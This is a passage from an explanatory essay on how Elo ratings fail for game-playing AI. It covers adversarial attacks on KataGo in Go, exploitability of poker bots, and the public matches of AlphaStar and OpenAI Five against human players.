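The adversary therefore beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary.

### One player, two ratings

The adversary's results against KataGo and against people imply different Elo ratings. Its 97.3% score against KataGo at 4,096 visits corresponds to odds of 36 to 1, which implies a rating about 620 points above KataGo's (400 × log₁₀(36) ≈ 620).

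The other rating starts from the 17-kyu rank and needs a conversion. Appendix E of the paper equates a level between 10 and 11 kyu with 1050 points on the European Go Federation's scale, and 2 dan with 2200. That is 100 points per rank, which puts 17 kyu at 400. The appendix also gives the federation's formula for the chance that player A, rated G_A, beats player B, rated G_B:

P = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − G_A) / (3300 − G_B))^7)

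Ilya Shikshin, the top European professional at the time, had a European rating of 2830. For a 17-kyu player against Shikshin, the fraction is 2900/470, or 6.17, and its seventh power is about 340,000. The 17-kyu player should win about one game in 340,000, equivalent to an Elo deficit of 2,213 points. Shikshin was also rated 2979 on Go Ratings, a worldwide list of professionals, so the 17-kyu player would be rated about 766 on that list. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo would be rated about 4500 with only 512 visits. The 3,734-point difference implies odds of more than 2 billion to 1 against the adversary. They measured a gain of roughly 150 points for each doubling of visits, so the odds at 4,096 visits would be nearly 30 billion to 1. In the actual games, the adversary won 973 out of 1,000.

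The conversion relies on several assumptions:

- A KGS rank means the same as a European rank. KGS ranks are in fact slightly generous, so correcting for this would lengthen the odds.
- The spacing of 100 points per rank continues down to 17 kyu.
- The European formula, designed for games between people, still holds at a gap of more than 2,400 points, where there are hardly any even games to check it.
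- Shikshin's two ratings describe the same strength, which links the European scale to the worldwide one.
- The estimate for KataGo, which also comes from adding up rating gaps, is about right.

None of these is secure, but the plausible errors are too small to matter. When Wang and colleagues estimated another program's human rating in different ways, the estimates differed by up to 640 points. An error of that size in KataGo's rating would still leave odds of about 50 million to 1. In human chess, real leads were about 65% of the listed ones, and shrinking the whole 3,734-point gap to 65% would still leave odds of more than a million to 1. The two ratings differ by more than 4,300 points, and only the additivity assumption can account for most of that difference.

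Balduzzi and colleagues' method for separating ratings from cycles can measure the failure. The three players here are the adversary, KataGo, and a 17-kyu person who wins half of their games against the adversary. The adversary leads KataGo by 620 points, and KataGo leads the person by at least 3,734. Subtracting everything that one rating per player can express leaves about 1,450 points in each pairing, in favour of the adversary over KataGo, KataGo over the person, and the person over the adversary. In the earlier example of three transitive players, the figure was 60.

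If the adversary, KataGo and the person all played each other equally often, the adversary would average 1.47 points from one game against each of the others, compared with 1.03 for KataGo and 0.5 for the person. The Elo ratings that best fit these results would put the adversary 116 points above KataGo, and KataGo 138 points above the person.

| Pairing | Actual score of the first player | Elo's prediction |
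|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 97.3% | 66% |
| KataGo against the 17-kyu person | practically 100% | 69% |
| Adversary against the 17-kyu person | 50% | 81% |

The same adversary ranks as a novice on KGS, where it played the public. Both ratings follow correctly from the games in their respective pools. More games would make each rating more precise but would not bring the two closer together.

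### Is this a counterexample to the spinning top?

Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts fewer cycles as play gets stronger. They argue that if the hypothesis applied to KataGo, comparisons involving such a strong player should be mostly transitive, but they found a large exception.

How serious the exception is depends on which version of the hypothesis one tests. Czarnecki and colleagues also give a formal version, in which the strategies of a game divide into layers and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. The layers must also first grow and then shrink in size from top to bottom. The adversary, KataGo and the novices form a cycle, so all three must belong to the same layer. So must anyone who beats the novices and loses to KataGo, which includes stronger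 amateurs and professionals. A player's layer therefore gives no information about the differences in skill that human ranks measure, because one layer covers everyone from 17 kyu to the world's best player. This is consistent with the definition, which even allows a game to have a single layer, though Czarnecki and colleagues remark that the structure isn't useful in that case.

Supporters of the hypothesis can answer that it describes nearly perfect play, and that KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its rating suggests. The cycle would then lie in the wide middle of the spinning top, where cycles are common. This answer fits Czarnecki and colleagues' warning that training can produce weak strategies. Their examples include the tricks that people found against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

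That answer is reasonable, and it preserves the hypothesis as a claim about the game itself. The experiments supporting the hypothesis did not look for adversarial policies. But the hypothesis then no longer gives a reason to trust high ratings. If KataGo can be hundreds of Elo points above the best human and still be in the wide middle, a high rating does not show that a player has reached the region where cycles are rare.

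### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's developer, gave his own explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates a point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about distant stones has to travel step by step through dozens of layers. A natural way for such a network to count a large group's liberties is to carry running totals along the group. If the total arriving at a stone from the east is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the total that continues west is four.

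This method works for a group that branches like a tree, with only one route between any two stones. In a ring, the totals can travel around the loop and include the same liberties two or three times. The ring then seems to have far more liberties than it does, and a group with many liberties is normally safe.

A correct method would have to keep track of which points it had already counted, which would take up more of the network's capacity. Wu thinks training gave KataGo little reason to learn such a method. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and that a notable case comes up among top professionals only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are extremely common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them.

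There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu reports that in many positions, breaking the ring removes the misjudgement even when the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by as little as one stone, with the ring closed in one and open in the other. They saw no clear difference up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (sets of values covering the whole board) differed sharply. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. This evidence does not directly show that the network counts liberties more than once. Wu is more than 70% confident, but only in the broader claim that the cause is a convolutional network combined with a shortage of examples.

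An experiment has since weakened the first half of that claim. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to a version of the cyclic adversary retrained against it. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the new program used 512 visits.

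The weakness therefore does not require convolution, though the type of network may affect how severe it is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used 24 of the adversary's games against KataGo to test a network that combines transformer and convolutional layers. This network evaluated the rings more accurately than a purely convolutional one, but Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable.

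They consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its misjudgements, because its opponent shares them. This fits the second half of Wu's account, because self-play determines which positions a network learns from. When Wu started a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games from ring positions, it evaluated many such positions far more accurately within two months, although attackers later found variants that still worked.

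The rarity of rings also explains why KataGo's rating did not reveal this weakness. If large rings appeared in 0.1% of games and KataGo lost all of those games, its score against an opponent it otherwise beats 75% of the time would fall to about 74.9%, a loss of less than one Elo point.

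## Average strength and exploitability

KataGo has a weakness that lowers its Elo rating by less than one point in ordinary play but can make it lose nearly every game to an opponent who targets it. A rating averages over the opponents a player has met, so it reflects only the small loss in ordinary play. Game theorists measure vulnerability to a targeted opponent with exploitability, the most that any opponent could gain against a player beyond what perfect play would allow.

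### Best responses in rock-paper-scissors

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and suppose that the players take each side of the game equally often, so that the rules favour neither. A strategy tells a player what to do in every situation, possibly with some randomness. Write u(π, σ) for the average payoff of strategy π against strategy σ. A best response to π is a strategy that holds π to its lowest payoff:

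b(π) = the σ that minimises u(π, σ)

A perfect strategy averages at least 0 against every opponent. The exploitability of π is the amount by which π falls short of that guarantee:

exploitability(π) = 0 − u(π, b(π))

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition of exploitability. Each side of the game has its own value under perfect play, and exploitability is the average shortfall from those values over the two sides.

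In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time is perfect and has an exploitability of 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to paper and has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. A third player chooses scissors 60% of the time, and rock and paper 20% each. The best response is rock, which wins 60% of the games and loses 20%, so this player's exploitability is 0.4.

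Suppose a pool contains one player who always chooses rock, one who chooses at random, and a great many who favour scissors in this way. If a draw counts as half a win, the rock player scores 70% against the scissors players, which puts it about 147 Elo points above them. The random player scores 50% against everyone.

| Player | Elo rating | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | about 147 | 1 |
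| Scissors 60% of the time | 0 | 0.4 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

The rock player has the highest rating but is also the most exploitable. If many paper players joined the pool, its rating would fall sharply, but its exploitability would still be 1, because exploitability does not depend on the pool.

Perfect play also doesn't guarantee the highest rating, since it avoids losses without exploiting mistakes. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly perfect program for Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, against a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The nearly perfect program won, but it gained only about 30% of what a best response would have gained. In a pool of opponents like the second program, a specialist in exploiting them would have the higher rating.

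In chess and Go, exploitability can fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent who finds one winning line can repeat it and win every time. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with this weakness is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn an exploit.

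### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Computing an exact best response requires working through every situation that can arise in the game. This is barely feasible for limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10^170. Researchers instead search for a strategy that does well against the player they are testing. No strategy can do better than a best response, so the result is a lower bound on the player's exploitability. If an attacker wins 97.3% of its games, playing black and white equally often, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.946, and a better attacker might raise that bound.

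A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program, then trained attackers against versions saved at different stages. The attack worked on the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not on versions saved after 100,000 or more. The program was still far from perfect, since it could not beat Stockfish above Stockfish's fifth level. The researchers think the attacker failed because it never won a game it could learn from.

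In an even clearer example from poker, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested different attacks on the same program, which distinguished every possible hand but considered only a few bet sizes. Their attacker lost heavily when it used the same bet sizes, by about 0.54 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of poker's two compulsory bets). A complete best response limited to those bets would have won 0.09. When they gave the attacker 56 bet sizes to use only in the last two rounds, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

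### Poker programs worse than folding

The main experiment in Lisý and Bowling's paper compares exploitability with competition results in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player game, each player holds two private cards, five public cards appear in stages, and players can bet any number of their remaining chips. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, so leading programs computed a strategy for a simplified game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, and then translated it back to the real game.

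In the Annual Computer Poker Competition, these programs were ranked by playing one another. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs of 2016, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier entries from the University of Alberta. They attacked each one with a method called local best response:

1. At the start of a hand, the attacker treats all the private hands its opponent could hold as equally likely.
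2. After each action by the opponent, it looks up how often the opponent's strategy would take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities.
3. On its own turn, it works out its expected winnings for each available action, assuming that nobody bets again after the opponent's reply, and takes the best one.

The method looks only one action ahead, but it won at least 3.3 big blinds per hand against every program. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, the average of the big blind and the small blind, which is half as large. The programs would therefore lose over four times as much to their worst opponent as they would by folding every hand.

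These figures show that average strength and exploitability can rank players in opposite orders. A player who always folds loses to anyone who stays in the hand, so it would come last in any competition, but its exploitability is exactly 0.75 big blinds per hand, far lower than that of any of the programs. The competition also ranked Slumbot above Act1, but the attack won about 4.0 big blinds per hand against Slumbot and 3.3 against Act1. The second reversal is less certain because both figures are lower bounds, and a better attack might change their order.

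In matches between the top three programs of 2016, the winning margin was always less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, under a hundredth of what the attack won. The competition's winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not available in time for testing, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its makers had simplified its strategy to fit the disk limit.

The attack requires knowing how the program would act with every hand it might hold, while a human opponent sees only the action taken. The results therefore show how far these programs were from perfect play, but not that a person could have won as much from them.

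### A replica of AlphaZero

In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of their own replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by self-play. Even without search, the replica's network won every game against two older Go programs. Wang and colleagues, who later trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, report that Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 90% of its games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

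The attacker exploited the end of the game. It played on until the board was nearly full and won under computer scoring when both players passed. The replica predicted that it would win until almost the end. Its network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly examined it until late in the game, and the network then greatly overrated the position that would follow. As with KataGo's early pass, human scoring would have hidden the mistake.

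More search made the replica harder to exploit: the attacker took much longer to learn but still succeeded. The experiment did not show whether developers could remove such weaknesses once they knew about them.

### Training on rings

David Wu tried to remove the cyclic weakness by adding ring positions to KataGo's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-written examples, and the share grew as people found new kinds of ring. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023 the network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original cyclic attacker. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker against this version, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

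Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo in two ways. The first, the gift attack, used the superko rule instead of rings. Superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones, expecting to take one back, but the rule prevents the recapture. The attacker has arranged the board so that, without the recapture, one of its dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the computing power that KataGo had used.

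In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about this research, Wu calls the gift a blind spot two or three moves deep. The superko rule almost never matters, and the same shape is usually harmless in real games. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. Searching ahead exposes such a shallow mistake more easily than it exposes a misjudged ring. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the cyclic attack, also won by hand with the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes, however, that the attack requires more precision as the number of visits rises.

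The second attack, which also used rings, won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero, over 200 games.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built larger rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it from an existing attacker took about 0.7% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker also won 35% of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, so the earlier figure of 27%, a lower bound, had understated that version's weakness.

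Training on some rings does not carry over well to others because rings vary in so many ways. Wu's examples include the ring's size, whether it encloses a protected empty space, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. These features can occur in any combination. Self-play explores the corresponding combinations for ordinary groups but rarely produces rings. Wu thinks an attacker finds one or two flaws more or less by chance and then keeps using them, so its style is weak evidence of how many other flaws remain.

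### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Defending against one attack at a time doesn't reveal the next, so Tseng and colleagues also automated the cycle of attack and defense. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, KataGo trained on games, 18% of them against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The researchers repeated this nine times.

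KataGo learned to stop each known attacker. At 256 visits, it soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and it remained strong against those from earlier rounds. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to defend against them.

But the last attacker, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues then trained two more attackers that were not part of the nine rounds. At 512 visits, one won 81% of games with less than 5% of the victim's computing power, and the other won 91%. At 4,096 visits, their win rates fell to 4% and 5%.

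*Iterated adversarial training*, a page that displays these games, describes the first of the two. The attacker induces KataGo to form bamboo joints, each a set of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. An opponent normally cannot separate the pairs, because if it plays in one half of the gap, the owner connects through the other. The attacker lets these joints become part of a large ring and surrounds it, leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It then threatens to cut a joint. KataGo connects the joint, which fills the ring's last spare liberty, when it could have saved the ring by capturing some of the attacker's stones.

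The table shows the attackers' win rates by the number of visits KataGo or the other victim used. The last column gives the computing power used to build each attacker, including any earlier attackers it was built from, as a share of the victim's. Dashes mark results that the paper does not state as a number.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
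| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo-joint ring | 81% | 4% | – | under 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second new attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

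The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The original attacker still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits, but several later attackers stopped working once their victims used a few thousand. Tseng and colleagues also noticed that one attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because training had ruled out other shapes.

Ordinary playing strength changed little. The official versions of KataGo kept improving while they trained on ring positions, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that even at 64 visits, the December 2023 and May 2024 versions were better than any human. At 4,096 visits each, the program hardened over nine rounds lost 66% of its games to the 2022 version it started from. Its estimated rating was 107 points lower, at 5017, but still more than 1,100 points above the highest rating any human had reached.

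A rating list would therefore place the hardened program below the original, even though the best known attack at 4,096 visits wins 59% of games against it, compared with 97% against the original. The rating is the right guide for choosing a program to analyse ordinary games. The hardened program looks like the better choice against a hostile opponent, though the true exploitability of both programs is unknown.

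### Changing the network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The new program's defeats rule out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. They are weaker evidence that such programs can be attacked with little computing power, because the attacker had used more of it than its victim. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), while adapting the attacker took 409 more, in addition to those used to train its predecessor.

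More worryingly, versions saved during the transformer's training lost more often to the original cyclic attacker as their ratings rose, and the losses showed no sign of falling later on. A convolutional network trained in the same way followed the same pattern, but became vulnerable at a lower level of strength. Training improved the programs' judgement of ordinary groups but did not correct their judgement of rings.

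### KataGo in 2026

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. On 29 July 2026, the project announced the first official release to support them on its training site and called the new networks stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. They joined the main training run in late August, and by mid-September the highest-rated network was a transformer.

Those ratings come from more than two million games, all between KataGo networks. The site warns that they may be slightly inflated for that reason, and says it includes a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. This variety helps with cycles among KataGo's own versions, but the games can't show how a network would do against an attacker trained to beat it, since no such attacker is in the pool.

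The results for the earlier transformer don't settle how robust the new ones are. Tseng and colleagues' network was small and was trained briefly, without hand-made ring positions. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness. KataGo's new networks are part of a much longer training run, to which Wu had been adding ring positions since 2022.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because capturing races have so many variations that some unusual combination with a large enough ring of stones will still defeat the network. A person, by contrast, can often grasp the idea from a few examples.

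### Is perfect robustness an unfair standard?

Every imperfect player has a best response that beats it, so one can object that exploitability sets a standard no real Go program could meet. KataGo is imperfect, and *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) studies how far it is from perfect play on endgame puzzles for which a solver can find the best moves. Human champions are imperfect too, and an attacker who could practise for millions of games against a champion whose play never changed might well find a strategy that always won.

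The objection holds when exploitability is reported only as a number, which in Go can be the same for KataGo and for a player who resigns on the first move. But some best responses are much harder to find than others, and Tseng and colleagues propose three tests that account for this.

The first test is whether a person of ordinary skill could have avoided the mistakes. An observer who knows where the program is about to go wrong would let such a person play those moves instead, without explaining why. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. All the defended programs fail. An amateur could usually have stopped the ring attacks in the experiments by capturing the group inside the ring in time, and could have avoided the gift attack by not offering the gift. The test ignores mistakes that people would also make, so a program can pass without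 playing perfectly.

The second test measures how much computing power it takes to train a successful attacker. A natural benchmark is the amount used to train the program itself, because anyone who uses that much in the same way can expect to produce an equally strong program and win half the games. The attackers that beat versions of KataGo in these experiments needed between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train their victims. These percentages are upper limits on what an attack requires, since researchers may have missed more efficient ones. The transformer passes this test so far, but only because nobody in the study found an attack that took less computing power than training the transformer did.

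The third test measures how quickly a program improves against an attacker when it is given more search. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly extra search helps a program beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Extra search helped less against the strongest ring attackers than against the copy, but it helped considerably against the gift and bamboo-joint attacks. A program can therefore do well on this test against one attacker and badly against another.

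Low exploitability is possible in some games. Lisý and Bowling note that the program Cepheus had essentially solved limit Texas hold'em by 2015, after more than 900 processor-years of computation. In Go, the attacks stop working on small boards. The gift attack and the last attacker of the nine rounds start to win in their characteristic ways at 11×11, and the bamboo-joint attack does so at 15×15. Stronger play may explain part of this, since Wu regards 8×8 Go as tentatively solved. A small board also leaves less room for a ring. Perfect play is not achievable on the full board, and it would be unreasonable to call KataGo weak for lacking it.

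It is more reasonable to expect that a program described as better than every human will not lose to a plan that a person can learn and carry out. This is the main argument of the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, and the defences do not yet prevent such losses. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert reproduced several of the new attacks, including the one on the transformer. The post's conclusion is correct if "superhuman" means that no person can reliably beat the program, but too strong if it describes results against people who play normally, because KataGo would still beat them all. An Elo rating earned without facing opponents who use these attacks supports only the claim that a program is superhuman against normal play.

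## Programs on human ladders and opponents who adapt

A program can get a human rating without any chain of comparisons by playing people on a public ladder. Its rating then comes from the same pool as theirs. But people learn from their games, and how much they learn about a program depends on whether they know what they are playing and how often they can play it. In 2019, DeepMind hid AlphaStar among ordinary StarCraft II players, while OpenAI invited the public to find ways of beating OpenAI Five, its program for Dota 2.

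### AlphaStar's anonymous games

In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races, gathers resources and builds an army, in real time and with only a partial view of the opponent. The official online service, Battle.net, matches players by a rating called MMR. Its model uses a normal curve, as Elo's first formula did. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the probability that a player rated r beats one rated s as approximately

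P = Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 400 MMR points predicts a 76% score, the same as a lead of 200 Elo points.

DeepMind trained a separate agent for each race and tested three stages of training. The earliest version, which had only learned to imitate human games, played 30 games per race and averaged 3,699 points, above 84% of players. The final version, after 44 days of further training, also played 30 games per race. It earned 6,275 points with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the highest of seven leagues, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that the final version won 61 of its 90 games.

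With 30 games per race, chance alone gives each rating a standard error of at least 130 points. The rating calculation seems sound, because when Vinyals and colleagues applied it to the last 200 matches of Dario Wünsch, a professional player on their team, they got 6,334, close to Battle.net's own average of 6,336. That put Wünsch slightly above AlphaStar's best race. About 180 players on the server ranked above the program.

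To make the comparison fair, DeepMind had AlphaStar view the game through a movable camera, as people do, and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. An earlier version without the camera had won all ten of its test games against Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, but critics objected to its speed and precision. The ladder games used four of the seven maps then in rotation, and AlphaStar played only people who had agreed to take part, as most players had.

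AlphaStar's human opponents did not know which of their games were against it. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, the game publisher's notice to players, presents the anonymous games as a blind trial. The secrecy broke down during the test of the middle version, when players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period and saw actions in replays that a person could hardly perform. DeepMind stopped that test while the ratings were still rising, and used more accounts for the final version.

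Because AlphaStar played anonymously, opponents could not study it, and its ratings describe its strength against people who had not prepared for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Against unprepared people, a single rating predicted AlphaStar's results well. Its win rate at different rating gaps closely followed the rating formula, as did the win rates of strong human players.

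Results inside AlphaStar's training league were much less orderly. The league contained main agents trained to beat everyone and exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the others. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. About 200 cycles involved only main agents, while about three million included at least one exploiter. No exploiter played on Battle.net, so the ladder ratings don't measure how AlphaStar performs against opponents of that kind.

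Training against exploiters did make the main agents harder for exploiters to beat. It is unknown whether people could have found a reliable way to beat the final version. Komincz had beaten a prototype in a live game in January 2019. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, he exploited an obvious failure to manage its units. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), he says he can still spot some weaknesses in the later version, but nobody had the chance to test them over a long series of games.

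### OpenAI Five against the public

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that one such match does not show how a program copes with everything people might try. OpenAI therefore opened Five to the public from 18 to 21 April, in an event called Arena. OpenAI (2019) said it wanted to learn to what extent Five was exploitable or "can otherwise be reliably beaten".

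OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. But 3,140 of its 7,215 wins were games that people abandoned, sometimes before the main part had started. Without those, it won 4,075 games and lost 42, or 99.0%. If all its opponents had been equally strong, the full record would put it 894 Elo points above them, and the record without abandoned games would put it 795 above, so counting abandoned games as wins adds about 100 points.

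The first human win came after 459 games, from Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. One team went on to win ten games in a row, and at most three others won three in a row. ONE Esports, a gaming news site, describes how the team with ten wins played:

- It avoided fights between whole teams and attacked Five's buildings along one of the map's three lanes.
- It killed Five's creeps, the computer-controlled soldiers that march along the lanes, before they could reach its base. As long as no creeps arrived, the buildings there were much harder to destroy.
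- Its heroes used invisibility, which Five handled badly, to attack buildings and escape.
- It bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and destroyed the Ancient quickly once it was exposed, because Five was slow to defend it.

Some of Five's weaknesses came from parts that OpenAI had written by hand, such as the order in which heroes buy items. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, told Vice for *We Will Win* that winning teams exploited these parts, slowly built up resources and never gave Five a fair fight. Players shared their findings on Reddit and Discord. The player Niklas Högström encouraged the others by pointing out that "They are not learning, but we humans are." OpenAI had switched off Five's learning for the event.

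The overall results barely show this learning. Five lost three of its first 1,000 games, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, and had lost nine of 1,932 when Vice published its article. From the thousandth game to the end, it lost about 0.6% of games, and the rate did not clearly rise. Yet at least one team won ten games in a row and had almost certainly become the favourite, since a team with an even chance in each game would do this only once in 1,024 attempts. That team's wins had little effect on the overall rate because thousands of other teams could not do the same.

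Players needed considerable skill to exploit the weaknesses. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the 115 people who beat Five had an average rating of 6,500, while OpenAI placed the 95th percentile of players at about 5,000. Brockman concluded that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out.

Arena's result is encouraging, but four days of human experiments are a weak test. KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues trained their adversary. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the team says it knows of no earlier attack that consistently beat top Go programs running substantial search, except by replaying specific sequences of moves. Arena also restricted the game to 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. Five lost an exhibition game in August 2018 when the audience deliberately chose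 bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018).

### How a frozen program loses rating points

Suppose a frozen program scores 75% against people rated 2000 who have never played it, which gives it a rating of 2191. A method of beating it then spreads, and people who know the method score 90% against it. If their ratings stay at 2000 because they mostly play other people, the program's rating falls toward 1618 as more of its opponents learn the method.

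| Share of games against people who know the method | Program's score | Program's rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 2191 |
| One in five | 62% | 2085 |
| Half | 42.5% | 1947 |

The program's code is the same in every row. Each rating correctly predicts the program's average score against the mixture of opponents in that row, but not its score against a particular person, which depends on whether that person knows the method.

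Something similar happened within a week to an earlier Dota 2 program. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot for one-on-one games that beat the professional Arteezy 10–0 and then Sumail, whom OpenAI considered the best one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. OpenAI then let visitors at a tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot, using any method they liked, and they found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player repeatedly lured the bot's creeps into a chase around the map until dozens were following and the bot's undefended tower fell. Another required precise early attacks, which several strong players managed.

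The bot could also improve when OpenAI trained it further. Before the matches against Arteezy and Sumail, the professional Pajkatt had won a game by buying an item that the bot had never faced so early in a game. OpenAI added this purchase to the bot's training. It expected similar training to fix the later exploits in one-on-one games, but wrote that the full game would need a system that could handle situations it had never seen.

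On an ordinary server, several such effects operate at once. Versions of KataGo without search have played on KGS, the Go server where Wang and colleagues tested their adversary, and ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th there. Wang and colleagues use these positions to estimate that the network alone plays roughly like a top-100 European player, but give three reasons for caution:

- People concentrate less on KGS than in tournaments. This makes a bot look stronger than it would against people at their best.
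- Some people may cheat by using an AI, which inflates human ratings and makes an honest bot look weaker by comparison.
- People can play the same unchanging bot repeatedly and adjust to it. Since KataGo's code and networks are public, they can also study it on their own computers. This lowers the bot's rating compared with anonymous play.

The errors go in different directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. KGS positions are also a rough guide to people's tournament strength. Wang and colleagues list eight strong players with both a KGS and a European rank. The player in 25th place on KGS was 6th in Europe, and the player in 40th place was 78th. Across all eight, the rank correlation between the lists is only 0.36. The sample is small and covers a narrow range of strength, but it shows that a bot's exact place among leading KGS players means little.

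### The dispute over "superhuman"

The forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that KataGo is not superhuman because strong amateurs can beat it with a known method. Kellin Pelrine, who beat KataGo with the cyclic attack, was a 6-dan amateur, a level the post compares to that of an international master in chess. The post warns that ordinary readers probably could not beat KataGo this way.

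One commenter objected that the human victories depended on a computationally intensive search for the weakness. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers. If someone uses an engine to find a refutation of one of Magnus Carlsen's openings and wins with it, people say they beat Carlsen, and the match score does not record where the winner's knowledge came from.

The commenter then imagined a perfect simulation of Carlsen that an attacker could query millions of times, and doubted whether a win found that way would be the person's own. The author answered that nobody can memorise a whole tree of variations, so the computer has to supply a general idea that the person must learn and apply in new positions. This is a good answer for the cyclic attack, because Pelrine used the attack without help in games that unfolded differently, but it would be a poor one for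 a memorised sequence of moves.

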